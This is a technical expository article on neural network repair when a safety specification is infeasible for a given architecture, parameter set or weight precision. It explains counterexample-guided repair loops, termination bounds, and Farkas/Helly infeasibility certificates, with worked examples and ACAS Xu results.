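# Infeasible specifications in neural network repair: when no network of the given architecture satisfies the property

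## The repair loop and what makes a specification infeasible

Neural network repair changes a trained network so that it meets a safety requirement it currently violates. The usual method alternates between a verifier, which looks for inputs on which the network violates the requirement, and a training procedure, which adjusts the network until it handles those inputs correctly. The process ends when the verifier finds no more violations. In some cases this can never happen, because no network of the given architecture can meet the requirement and still do its ordinary job. More training then cannot help, and the engineer has to change the requirement or the architecture.

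A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a fixed function, the activation. Most work on repair uses the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This makes the network piecewise linear, so with one input its graph consists of straight segments joined at kinks. Training chooses the multipliers and the added constants, which are together called the weights, θ. The architecture is the number of layers, their widths and their activations, which training does not choose. Repair changes the weights and keeps the architecture.

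The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 networks. Each network takes five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice; the aircraft gets the one with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,300 weights. One of the safety requirements, φ2, states that when an intruder is far away and slow, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, which would make it the least advised option. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) counted 34 networks that violate φ2.

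A property pairs a set of inputs with a set of outputs, and a network satisfies it if every input in the first set produces an output in the second. A specification is a set of properties. A counterexample is an input on which the network violates one of them.

### The repair problem and the loop

Boetius and colleagues write repair as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

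Here X is the input set of the property, and g(θ, x) is the margin by which the network's output at x satisfies the property. If the output must be at least 0.5, for example, g is the output minus 0.5. A negative g means that x is a counterexample, and the more negative it is, the worse the violation. J measures performance, such as the training loss or the distance from the original weights. X usually contains infinitely many points, so finitely many weights must satisfy infinitely many constraints.

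In this form accuracy is only a preference, expressed in J, and the optimiser may sacrifice as much of it as it must to satisfy the constraints. That makes many specifications trivially satisfiable. A network that gives all five pieces of advice the same score on every input satisfies φ2, so a repair that may change the output layer can always satisfy φ2 on its own. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) kept accuracy in the training loss and had less extreme results. It repaired 28 of 36 ACAS Xu instances, and on 27 of these the repaired network gave the original's advice on at least 98% of sampled inputs. On the remaining one, network N2,7, the two networks agreed on 14.5% of sampled inputs, although the scores had moved by only 0.15 on average. This repair still counted as a success because no constraint ruled out such a change in advice.

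Users who cannot accept such a result have to add accuracy requirements as further hard constraints, such as keeping certain outputs within a tolerance or keeping the error on a data set below a bound. There may then be no network that satisfies all the constraints.

The repair loop deals with the infinitely many constraints by handling a few at a time. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) proposed an early version in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*. Boetius and colleagues analyse the following version, which adds accuracy constraints.

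1. The removal step looks for weights that minimise J while meeting the accuracy constraints and g(θ, x) ≥ 0 at each counterexample collected so far. In the first round there are none.
2. The verifier searches X for an input at which these weights violate the property.
3. If there is no such input, the loop stops with a repaired network. Otherwise it adds the input to the collection and goes back to the removal step.

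An optimal verifier returns the input with the largest violation. An early-exit verifier returns the first counterexample it finds. This takes less computation, but some guarantees that the repair loop terminates no longer hold.

A model with a single weight θ illustrates the loop. Its output is θ − x, which must be non-negative for all x between 0 and 1, and J is |θ|. With no counterexamples yet, the removal step returns θ = 0. An optimal verifier then returns x = 1, where the output is −1. The removal step now has to satisfy θ − 1 ≥ 0, so it returns θ = 1, and the verifier finds no further violation. This θ also minimises J for the full problem, because the removal step minimised J under fewer constraints and its result satisfies all of them.

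### A running example

The smallest interesting case has one input x between 0 and 1 and one output y(x). The accuracy constraints are |y(0)| ≤ 0.1 and |y(1)| ≤ 0.1. The safety property is y(x) ≥ 0.5 for every x from 0.4 to 0.6. Together, the constraints require the output to start near zero, rise in the middle and come back down.

Many functions do this, but no straight line does, and neither does any network with one hidden ReLU. A network with two hidden ReLUs can. Only the architecture differs between these cases; the specification and the data are the same.

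### Five ways to have no solution

Whether a solution exists depends on the parameter set, which is the set of weight settings that repair may choose from. A specification is infeasible, relative to a parameter set and a list of accuracy constraints, if no setting in the parameter set satisfies the specification and all the accuracy constraints together. This definition does not depend on J or on computing time. The literature uses the word loosely. For example, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) calls ordinary repair "computationally infeasible", meaning that it takes too long.

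Repair methods differ widely in which parameters they may change and by how much. Boetius and colleagues let every weight take any real value. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, defines repair with an explicit parameter set and a limit on how many weights may differ from the original. Goldberger and colleagues change only one layer, with each weight changing by at most δ, and their toy network shows that this bound can determine whether a repair exists. The network has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two outputs, and it gives the input (3, 4) label 2. The task is to get label 1 by changing the four weights of the first layer. On this input the two hidden units have weighted sums of −5 and 2, so their values after the ReLU are 0 and 2. Label 1 requires the first value to be at least as large as the second. Changes of at most δ per weight shift each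 sum by at most 7δ. The smallest sufficient change lowers the second sum to zero, where the two values tie and the requirement just holds. This requires δ ≥ 2/7, or about 0.29, so the repair is infeasible with δ = 0.2 and feasible with δ = 0.3.

Infeasibility can enter at five points, and the running example has a version of each.

1. No function satisfies the specification. Add a second property, y(x) ≤ 0.4 on [0.5, 0.7], and the two properties contradict each other between 0.5 and 0.6.
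2. Some function satisfies the specification, but none also satisfies the accuracy constraints. Add a data point that requires |y(0.5)| ≤ 0.1, in the middle of the region where safety requires at least 0.5.
3. Some function satisfies everything, but no network of this architecture computes one. This is the running example with a straight line or a single hidden ReLU.
4. Some network of this architecture works, but none with these frozen layers or weight bounds. Take two hidden ReLUs and limit every multiplier to at most 0.5 in size. The output can then climb at a slope of at most 0.5, and it needs a slope of 1 to get from 0.1 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.4.
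5. Real-valued weights work, but no weights at the precision of the hardware do. Suppose a chip stores each weight as −1, 0 or 1. Two hidden ReLUs with real weights between −1 and 1 can solve the example, but with only these three values every kink falls at 0, at 1 or outside the interval, and what remains is a straight line.

The order matters because each point narrows the candidates left by the previous one. If no real-valued weights work, no stored weights will either, but a proof about three-valued weights leaves the real-valued question open. The point at which no candidates remain determines what would help. A larger network cannot resolve a contradiction between the specification and the data, and giving up the original specification may be unnecessary if unfreezing a layer would be enough.

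Stored precision is the easiest of these to overlook. Wurm points out that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them, and argues that rounding changes the problem being solved. In his analysis, the continuous and rounded problems fall into different complexity classes. A network that passed the verifier before rounding therefore has to pass it again afterwards, and if it fails then, the cause may be the rounding rather than a poor repair.

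### Why a failed search is not a proof

When a repair loop runs out of time, or its removal step cannot eliminate the counterexamples, it is hard to tell whether the specification is infeasible or merely hard to satisfy. Most removal steps use gradient descent, which makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss. It can get stuck where no small change helps, even though a distant setting of the weights would work. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that gradient descent also cannot rule out that different hyperparameters (settings of the training procedure, such as its step size) would have led to a better solution, so the user keeps trying combinations.

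The ACAS Xu experiments contain several false alarms of this kind. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared their tool, SpecRepair, with DL2, a training method that adds logical constraints to the loss. DL2 failed on 33 of the 36 instances, and SpecRepair repaired 25 of those 33. SpecRepair reached its three-hour limit on six instances, including φ2 for the networks N2,5 and N2,6. Two years later, Boetius and colleagues repaired both networks with the same architecture and about 99% agreement with the original advice, which they attribute to better interaction with the verifier. In their other experiments, the removal step could not remove all the counterexamples found by one search tool but succeeded on those found by another.

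A cleaner measurement comes from a case in which the right answer is known. Boetius and colleagues took 100 straight-line models from learned database indexes, where each model predicts the position of a key in a sorted list, and required every prediction to be within 100 places of the truth. For a straight line the worst error over an interval always lies at one of its ends. The infinitely many constraints therefore shrink to a finite list, and an exact solver can find the best line or establish that there is none. It found one for 72 of the 100 models. The other 28 are real instances of an architecture that is too small: a table of the true positions would satisfy the specification, and no straight line does. (The solver asked for a safety margin of 0.01 of a place, which hardly matters next to a bound of 100.)

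On the same models, SpecRepair, limited to two rounds, succeeded 58 times. Ouroboros, an older method that adds the counterexamples to the training data and refits the line for up to five rounds, succeeded 30 times. SpecRepair therefore failed on 14 models that had a solution, and Ouroboros failed on 42, more than half of its 70 failures. With the error bound loosened to 150 places, only 3 models were infeasible, but Ouroboros still failed on 23. The caps on rounds surely caused some of these failures, but real tools have caps too, and their users see only that the repair did not work.

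Even when suitable weights exist, there is a theoretical reason to expect that a training procedure may not find them. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Blum and Rivest about a network of three units, each of which outputs 0 or 1. Deciding whether any weights make this network classify a given list of examples correctly is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The result concerns the worst case, and many instances may still be easy.

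A proof of infeasibility has to rule out every setting in the parameter set. The repair loop sometimes produces one as a by-product. For example, adding the accuracy constraint |y(0)| ≤ 0.5 to the earlier one-weight model θ − x requires |θ| ≤ 0.5. The first round goes as before, and the verifier returns x = 1. The removal step then needs a θ that satisfies both θ ≥ 1 and |θ| ≤ 0.5, which is impossible. The full problem contains the same two constraints, so it has no solution either. This contradiction can be checked by hand, and a checkable proof of this kind is called an infeasibility certificate. Gradient descent on the same two constraints would have stopped at a value of θ that still violated at least one of them, without showing whether a solution existed.

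Some methods have exact removal steps and can therefore show that no repair exists, but only within the set of parameters they can change. If Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program has no solution, no change to the chosen layer works in their modified kind of network, though changing another layer might. Methods without exact steps should report failure as inconclusive. To repair networks that control physical systems, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) searches for safe alternative actions at progressively earlier times. If the search reaches the starting states without finding any, the procedure returns "Unknown". A safe controller could still exist, because the procedure overestimates where the system can go and may not have tried every action.

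## What the loop does when no solution exists

When the problem is infeasible, the repair loop cannot produce a repaired network. Either the removal step shows that the constraints collected so far conflict, or the loop runs until someone stops it. The outcome depends on the removal step, the verifier and the parameter set.

### One conflict, two removal steps

In a simpler version of the running example, a straight line replaces the network. Its values at the two ends are u = y(0) and v = y(1). The accuracy constraints keep both between −0.1 and 0.1, and the safety property requires the line to be at least 0.5 for x from 0.4 to 0.6. In the first round, the removal step returns a line that meets the accuracy constraints. Such a line never rises above 0.1 between the two ends, so every input in the safety region is a counterexample. If the verifier returns x = 0.5, where the line's value is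 (u + v)/2, the second removal step needs (u + v)/2 ≥ 0.5 with u and v at most 0.1. An exact solver reports a conflict, which proves that the problem is infeasible.

SpecRepair, the tool of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, has a gradient-based removal step. It adds a penalty to the training loss for each counterexample that the network still violates, in proportion to the violation, and retrains. If a violation survives, it doubles that counterexample's penalty weight and trains again. Suppose we treat the two accuracy constraints in the same way, start all three penalty weights at 1 and ignore the ordinary training loss. Lifting the whole line above 0.1 by some amount then costs twice that amount in accuracy penalties and saves it only once at the counterexample, so the line settles at 0.1. The counterexample's weight doubles to 2, which only balances the costs, and then to 4. Now lifting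 the line pays, and it rises to 0.5, where the counterexample is satisfied and both accuracy constraints are violated. Their weights double twice, to 4 each, and the line drops back to 0.1. The weights keep growing and the line keeps moving between 0.1 and 0.5 for as long as the program runs. (SpecRepair itself leaves accuracy in the training loss and never doubles its weight, so there the counterexample would eventually win at the expense of accuracy.)

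In practice, failures do seem to occur inside the removal step. Boetius and colleagues report that their failed repairs either ran out of time or got stuck removing counterexamples, and that no run took an unusually large number of rounds. On a small network that predicts whether two particles collide, 10 to 12 of 100 repairs failed, depending on which tool searched for counterexamples. All 100 specifications are feasible as written, because they allow ties between the two classes and a network that always scores both classes equally satisfies them. The experiments added a margin of 0.0001, which rules out exact ties.

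### How existing tools stop

In the algorithm given by Boetius and colleagues, the loop ends only when verification succeeds. Each round starts by setting θ to a minimiser of the removal problem. If the constraints conflict, no minimiser exists, and the algorithm has no branch for this case, so an implementation has to add one.

SpecRepair stops after a fixed number of rounds, but the penalty loop within each round exits only when the network handles every counterexample. If conflicting requirements make that impossible, the loop runs until an external time limit stops it. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues sort the results into success, failure, timeout and unknown (the verifier could not decide whether the final network was safe), with no category for infeasible specifications.

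*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents nRepair, a tool that stops at explicit limits. nRepair splits the input set into parts and repairs a copy of the network for each part on which the network violates the property. It finds a counterexample, picks the neuron with the most influence on the violation, replaces that neuron's output with a constant and adjusts the constant step by step. The tool returns "None" when it reaches the limit on changed neurons (5% of the network, or 15 for ACAS Xu), when every neuron has used its 50 permitted adjustments, or when time runs out.

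For the ACAS Xu network N4,8, nRepair failed on two of nine parts, but a repair of this type exists for both if the limit of 15 neurons is lifted. One such repair fixes all 50 neurons of the last hidden layer at their values for any input on which "clear of conflict" does not get the highest score, which makes the output constant and safe throughout the part. A result of "None" therefore means at most that 15 neurons are too few, and because the search is greedy, it does not prove even that. Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm at run time whenever an input falls into an unrepaired part, which is sensible whether or not a repair exists.

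In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin describe a loop that trains a new network from random weights in every round. Between rounds, it takes up to 50 counterexamples, moves each output to the nearest permitted value, and adds the corrected examples and further samples around them to the training data. It stops only when the network passes verification. They restrict the method to "realizable" properties, meaning that some function satisfies them. This excludes contradictory properties but does not ensure that a network of the chosen size can satisfy the rest. They argue that a sufficiently large ReLU network exists and that, by results from learning theory, the loop ends with high probability, but this argument does not cover a network whose size is fixed in advance. The definition of "realizable" also allows discontinuous functions,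 which no ReLU network can compute.

Their experiments show that an engineer could easily mistake a long run for a sign that no solution exists. The networks score how appropriate various actions are for a household robot, and one property states that mopping near a person must never score higher than mopping near an animal. Any network with constant output satisfies this, so the problem is feasible for every architecture they tried. With six hidden layers of nine neurons and a learning rate of 0.01, the loop finished in 9 rounds and about six minutes. With a learning rate of 0.0001, it needed 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and the test loss rose from 0.060 to 0.161.

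### When finitely many examples prove the point

Program synthesis, the task of finding a program that meets a specification among those a grammar allows, has the same difficulty. The usual algorithm is the same loop, with a program in place of the weights. Researchers call a synthesis problem with no solution "unrealizable", which corresponds to "infeasible" here, and the grammar corresponds to the parameter set.

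*Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a program that should return the larger of two numbers x and y. The grammar allows only x, y, 0, 1 and addition, so every program computes ax + by + c for some non-negative whole numbers a, b and c. There are infinitely many such programs, but four inputs are enough to rule them all out. The input (0, 0) forces c = 0, (1, 0) forces a = 1 and (0, 1) forces b = 1. The program then returns 2 on (1, 1), where it should return 1.

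One lemma shows that if there is a finite set of examples on which no allowed program works, the whole problem has no solution. A second lemma shows that the converse is false, because some problems have no solution even though every finite set of examples has an allowed program that works on all of it.

In the proof of the second lemma, the program should return its input x unchanged, where x can be any non-negative whole number. The grammar allows constants, addition and tests of the form "if x equals this number", but the program may not output x itself. Each program is finite, so it can return only finitely many different values and can't be correct on every input. But a program that works like a lookup table, with lines such as "if x is 3, return 3", can satisfy any finite list of examples. Every new counterexample adds a line to the table, so the loop never ends.

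Hu and colleagues built NOPE, a tool that looks for finite conflicts. It turns the grammar into a program that makes arbitrary choices, and each possible run builds one allowed candidate and evaluates it on all the examples. A standard software verifier then tries to prove that no run gets every example right. They tested NOPE on 132 problems that they had made unsolvable, for instance by allowing one "if" fewer than the task needs. NOPE proved 59 of them unsolvable, using between one and nine examples each and taking about 16 seconds on average. Existing solvers timed out on all of these. NOPE succeeded on all 45 problems with unsuitable constants, but on only 13 of the 57 with too few "ifs" and one of the 30 with too few additions.

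The conflict check often becomes too hard. On the task of finding the largest of four numbers, NOPE had collected 17 examples when the search for a matching program exceeded its ten-minute limit. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020) later gave an exact procedure for this check in linear integer arithmetic with conditionals, and the accompanying tool raised the total to 70 of the 132. Even an exact check cannot help when no finite conflict exists.

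### Two regions that touch

Both lemmas have counterparts for neural networks. The first carries over directly. For the second, consider a network with one input and two properties:

y(x) ≤ 0 for x in [0, 0.5], and y(x) ≥ 1 for x in (0.5, 1].

A function that jumps from 0 to 1 just after 0.5 satisfies both, so the specification is realizable in the sense of Zavatteri and colleagues. But no ReLU network of any size satisfies both, because ReLU networks are continuous and satisfying both requires a discontinuity.

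Any finite sample still has a solution. Let a be the largest sampled input up to 0.5 and b the smallest one above it. The network

y(x) = (max(0, x − a) − max(0, x − b)) / (b − a)

is 0 up to a, rises in a straight line and is 1 from b onwards. It fits the whole sample with two hidden ReLUs. Its slope between a and b is 1/(b − a), so as the counterexamples close in on 0.5 from both sides, the weights have to grow without limit. A gap of 0.01 requires a slope of 100, and a gap of 0.0001 a slope of 10,000. The removal step succeeds every time.

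The cause here is that the second region, (0.5, 1], omits its endpoint 0.5. A continuous output that is at least 1 everywhere on this region is also at least 1 at 0.5, so adding the endpoint excludes no acceptable network. The two properties then directly contradict each other at x = 0.5. When networks are continuous and requirements have the form g ≥ 0, replacing every input set with its closure never excludes an acceptable network, so it is worth doing before any repair.

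Closed and bounded input sets are not enough, however. Take a network with a single free weight θ, which two hidden ReLUs use with opposite signs:

y(x) = max(0, θx − 1) + max(0, 1 − θx) = |θx − 1|.

The property is y(x) ≥ 0.5 for all x in [0, 1]. The weight θ must be at least 3, and the removal step favors small θ. No permitted weight satisfies the property, because the output is zero at x = 1/θ. The loop starts with θ = 3, and an optimal verifier returns x = 1/3. Raising the output to 0.5 there requires θ = 4.5, which moves the violation to x = 1/4.5, and the next weight is 6.75. Each round multiplies the weight by 1.5 and moves the violation closer to x = 0 but never removes it.

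### A bound on the number of rounds

But if the weight in the last example is also limited to θ ≤ 10, no allowed value satisfies even the first three counterexamples, which require θ ≥ 10.125.

The general reason is compactness. If a problem is infeasible, every permitted setting of the weights has a counterexample. When g is continuous in the weights, the same input is also a counterexample for all sufficiently similar settings. If the parameter set is closed and bounded, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, and their inputs form a finite conflict. In the touching-regions example with a maximum slope of 100, the inputs 0.5 and 0.505 form a conflict, because rising from 0 to 1 between them takes a slope of 200.

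A finite conflict therefore exists, but the loop still has to find it. The following conditions ensure that it does so within a bounded number of rounds.

- The parameter set is closed and lies within distance R of some central setting in p dimensions, where p is the number of weights that repair may change.
- The input set X is closed and bounded.
- The margin g(θ, x) is continuous, and for each x it changes by at most L times the distance between two settings of the weights. (It is "L-Lipschitz in θ".)
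- The verifier is optimal, and the removal step is exact.

For simplicity, the parameter set here excludes settings that break an accuracy constraint. Let v(θ) be the worst violation at θ, meaning the largest value of −g(θ, x) over X. If the problem is infeasible, v(θ) is positive for every permitted θ. Since v is continuous and the parameter set is closed and bounded, v has a positive minimum, ε. So for every permitted θ, some input violates the property by at least ε.

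Suppose that round i produces the weights θᵢ and that the verifier answers with xᵢ. Because the verifier is optimal, g(θᵢ, xᵢ) ≤ −ε. Any later weights θⱼ have to satisfy the constraint at xᵢ, so g(θⱼ, xᵢ) ≥ 0. The margin at xᵢ has therefore changed by at least ε, which requires

‖θⱼ − θᵢ‖ ≥ ε/L.

All the weights that the loop tries are thus at least ε/L apart, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points. To count them, put a ball of radius ε/(2L) around each. The balls do not overlap, and they all fit in a ball of radius R + ε/(2L). Comparing volumes shows that their number N satisfies

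N ≤ (1 + 2RL/ε)^p.

After at most N rounds, the removal step has no parameter values left to try and reports a conflict, which proves the problem infeasible. In the one-weight example with θ between 3 and 10, R is 3.5, L is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the bound is 15, but the loop needed only three counterexamples.

The weights must be bounded because they could otherwise grow without limit, as they did above. If the parameter set is not closed, the worst violation can approach zero without reaching it, which leaves no positive ε. This can happen with an accuracy constraint on the share of correct labels unless ties count as correct. A closed and bounded X ensures that there is a largest violation for the verifier to return. It also keeps L finite, because in a term such as θx the effect of changing θ grows with x. A ReLU network with bounded weights and inputs always has a finite L, but it can be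 very large because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. The spacing depends on a violation of at least ε, which the optimal verifier supplies. For this argument, the removal step must find suitable weights whenever they exist and report a conflict otherwise, but it does not have to minimise J.

For networks of realistic size, the bound is too large to be a useful forecast. Even if 2RL/ε were only 1, the 13,300 or so weights of an ACAS Xu network would give a bound of about 2 to the power of 13,300, a number with about 4,000 digits. Repairing only the output layer leaves 255 weights and a bound of about 10^77. The formula is often a large overestimate. When 2RL/ε = 1, for example, only two points that far apart fit in the ball. At smaller spacings, however, the number of points that fit does grow exponentially with p. An engineer also can't use the bound as a stopping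 rule, because ε is unknown until someone has solved the problem. The argument does establish that, under these conditions, the loop cannot run forever on an infeasible problem. Better bounds require a different kind of loop, which a later section describes.

### Linear models, unbounded inputs and early-exit verifiers

Boetius and colleagues studied when the loop terminates, with repairable networks in mind. The table lists their results and what each implies for infeasible problems, assuming the removal step is exact.

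| Model and input set | Does the loop terminate? (Boetius and colleagues) | On an infeasible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Output linear in x, such as linear regression; X a closed polytope | Yes | Proves infeasibility, at the latest when it has used every corner of X |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron; X a box | Yes, if the verifier returns corners | The same |
| Neural network; X bounded | Open in 2023 | Proves infeasibility if X is closed and the weights are bounded; otherwise may run forever |
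| Neural network; X unbounded | Not always | May run forever |
| Any model, with an early-exit verifier | Not always | May run forever, even with bounded weights |

Both positive results hold because an optimal verifier can always return a corner of the input region, and there are finitely many corners. When the margin is linear in x, its lowest value over a polytope occurs at a corner. No corner can be a counterexample twice, because the removal step keeps the constraint from the first time. A box with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, has 32 corners, so if the problem is infeasible, the loop reaches a conflict after at most 32 counterexamples per property, even if the weights are unbounded. The proof for single neurons is similar, since their output only rises or only falls as any one input changes. When the constraints are also linear in the weights, the conflict comes with a short certificate,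 which the next section explains.

For unbounded inputs, the counterexample of Boetius and colleagues has one weight θ and two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x), whose sum must be at least 1 for every real x. J is the first output, so the removal step favors θ ≥ 0. The loop can start at θ = 0, receive x = 0, move to θ = 1, receive x = 1, and so on forever. It moves further each round from θ = −1, which is a solution. If the parameter set is restricted to θ ≥ 0, the problem becomes infeasible, but the loop can go through exactly the same weights and counterexamples, so its record cannot be used to tell the feasible problem from the infeasible one.

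The result on early-exit verifiers uses the model θ − x from the previous section, with x between 0 and 1. In round N, the verifier may return the counterexample 1/2 − 1/(N + 2), which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on. The removal step raises θ just enough each time, so θ approaches 0.5 and never reaches the solution at θ = 1. With the limit |θ| ≤ 0.5, no solution exists, but the same sequence keeps the loop running forever. All the counterexamples lie below 0.5, so their constraints never conflict with the limit. The input x = 1 would have shown in the first round that the problem is infeasible.

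But optimal verifiers are slow. In the ACAS Xu experiments of Boetius and colleagues, repair with the early-exit verifier succeeded on all 34 networks, while with the optimal verifier it timed out on about one in six. Early-exit verifiers become safe to use with bounded weights if the removal step requires a margin of δ > 0 at each collected counterexample while the verifier still checks for g ≥ 0. Removing a counterexample then raises the margin at that input from below zero to at least δ, so successive weights are more than δ/L apart, and the volume argument works with δ in place of ε. The loop ends either with a repaired network or with a proof that no permitted weights satisfy the specification with margin δ. In the example with |θ| ≤ 0.5, a margin of 0.05 produces a conflict by the tenth counterexample.

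SpecRepair's margin of 0.0001 has this form. The margin may partly explain why Boetius and colleagues saw no endless runs with early-exit verifiers, though for thousands of weights the bound is much too large to explain how few rounds they needed. SpecRepair's gradient-based removal step also cannot prove a conflict, so the margin alone would not give it an answer on an infeasible problem.

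## Proving infeasibility when the weights enter linearly

In some models, the output is linear in the weights that repair may change. A straight line y = wx + b is linear in w and b. The same holds for a network in which only the last layer may change. The fixed layers turn each input x into a list of numbers, the features h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on, and the output is w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + b. Plotted against x, this output can have many kinks, but at any single input the features are fixed numbers and only the weights are unknown. (Changing a single inner layer can also lead to linear constraints, which a later section covers.)

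Each counterexample then adds linear inequalities on the weights, provided the property limits the outputs by linear inequalities. For instance, if a straight line wx + b must reach at least 0.5 at x = 0.5, the constraint is 0.5w + b ≥ 0.5. The removal step becomes a linear program if J is linear and a quadratic program if J is a squared error. Solvers handle both exactly, apart from rounding, so they either find the best weights or prove that no weights satisfy the constraints.

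Linearity in the weights is a different condition from the linearity in x that guaranteed termination in the previous section. A straight line meets both conditions, but a last layer on fixed features is generally linear only in the weights. Its removal step is therefore exact, but the verifier may return counterexamples from anywhere in the input set.

### Farkas' lemma and the straight line

Suppose the constraints collected so far are aᵢ · θ ≤ cᵢ for i = 1, …, k, where θ is the list of p adjustable weights. Farkas' lemma, in the version used by Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (1999), in *Some Structural and Algorithmic Properties of the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem*, states that exactly one of the following holds:

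- some θ satisfies all k inequalities;
- there are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that Σλᵢaᵢ = 0 and Σλᵢcᵢ < 0.

Both cannot hold. Multiplying each inequality by its λᵢ and adding the results gives an inequality that every solution θ must satisfy. Its left side is zero for every θ and its right side is negative, so it reduces to 0 ≤ (a negative number), which is false.

The previous section showed that three constraints of the running example are enough to rule out every straight line. The table gives their multipliers, with the signs of the safety constraint at x = 0.5 reversed to put it in "≤" form.

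| Constraint | Multiplier | Coefficient of w | Coefficient of b | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y(0) ≤ 0.1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/10 |
| y(1) ≤ 0.1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/10 |
| −y(0.5) ≤ −0.5 | 1 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Weighted sum | | 0 | 0 | −2/5 |

The sum is 0 ≤ −0.4, which is false, so no choice of w and b works. The proof does not use the lower accuracy limits, y(0) ≥ −0.1 and y(1) ≥ −0.1, so dropping them would not make the specification feasible.

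The harder half of the lemma is that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is no solution. Eliminating the weights one at a time shows why. The three constraints limit b as follows:

b ≤ 0.1, b ≤ 0.1 − w and b ≥ 0.5 − 0.5w.

A suitable b exists exactly when the lower limit is no greater than either upper limit, which requires w ≥ 0.8 and w ≤ −0.8. Eliminating w in the same way leaves 0.8 ≤ −0.8, which is false. Each step adds positive multiples of earlier inequalities, so the contradiction is a weighted sum of the original constraints, with the first two counted once each and the third twice. Halving these weights gives the multipliers in the table.

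The same procedure works for any finite list of linear inequalities. If only true statements remain at the end, working backwards produces a solution. If a false one remains, the multipliers can be recovered from the steps that produced it. Elimination can create a huge number of intermediate inequalities, so solvers use faster methods, which can also return the multipliers.

### Checking the proof without trusting the solver

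Finding the multipliers may take a large, complicated program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) tests that no multiplier is negative, that the weighted coefficients sum to exactly zero, and that the weighted right sides sum to less than zero. If all three tests pass, the inequalities have no common solution, regardless of how the solver found the multipliers.

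The checker uses exact fractions because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds. Rounding can also cause errors in the solver itself. According to its documentation, numerical issues can cause Gurobi, the commercial solver that Boetius and colleagues used, to report a model as infeasible and then fail to explain the conflict because it finds the model feasible. Solvers also usually return rounded multipliers, so the coefficients cancel only approximately. One remedy is to keep the constraints whose multipliers are clearly above zero and solve the cancellation equations again in fractions.

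For repair, someone must also check that the inequalities follow from the requirements. In the running example, they must confirm that 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and that the safety property requires an output of at least 0.5 there. If the repair changes only the last layer, they must also recompute the fixed features. Suppose the fixed part is a single ReLU, h(x) = max(0, x − 0.2), and the output is vh(x) + b. The features at 0, 1 and 0.5 are 0, 0.8 and 0.3. The multipliers 5/8, 3/8 and 1 cancel both v and b and again give 0 ≤ −0.4. A different feature value at 0.5 would need different multipliers, so an error in the features can invalidate the proof.

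Network verifiers already produce certificates of this kind. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a proof as a tree of cases, with a vector of Farkas multipliers for each final case. The checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) comes with a formal proof of soundness. In these proofs the weights are fixed and the unknowns are the inputs and the values inside the network, so a certificate shows that one particular network has no counterexample. A repair certificate rules out every network in the parameter set, because the weights are the unknowns and the inputs are fixed.

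### How small a certificate can be

With p adjustable weights, a proof of infeasibility never needs more than p + 1 constraints, even if the repair loop has collected thousands of counterexamples. This follows from Helly's theorem, which Amenta, De Loera and Soberón (2015), in *Helly's Theorem*, state for a finite family of convex sets in d-dimensional space: if every d + 1 or fewer of them have a point in common, then all of them do. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. In repair, the space is the space of weights, and the weights that satisfy one linear inequality form a half-space, which is convex. So if all the constraints together have no solution, some p + 1 or fewer of them have none.

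Gokavarapu derives the same limit for Farkas multipliers by counting equations. Making the coefficients cancel imposes p equations on the multipliers, and fixing their sum imposes one more. If more than p + 1 multipliers are nonzero, they can be varied without breaking these equations or raising the right side. Since their sum stays the same, at least one multiplier falls, and the change can continue until one of them reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most p + 1 nonzero multipliers.

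For a straight line, p is 2, so the limit is three constraints, and the running example needs all three. If only the output layer of an ACAS Xu network is free, there are 255 weights, so 256 constraints are enough to prove infeasibility for any infeasible specification that sets linear limits on the scores. The previous section's bound on the number of rounds for the same layer was about 10^77. The loop can take many more rounds than the proof has constraints, because it may collect many other inputs before it finds the ones the proof needs.

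Helly's theorem does not always apply to repair problems, because infinitely many constraints can conflict even when every finite subset of them can be satisfied, as in the previous section. This can happen even with linear constraints. For example, if θ − x must be non-negative for every x ≥ 0, a large enough θ works for any finite list of inputs, but no θ works for every x. If the parameter set is closed, bounded and convex, and the constraints have the form g ≥ 0, such cases cannot occur and the limit of p + 1 applies again, counting the whole parameter set as one constraint.

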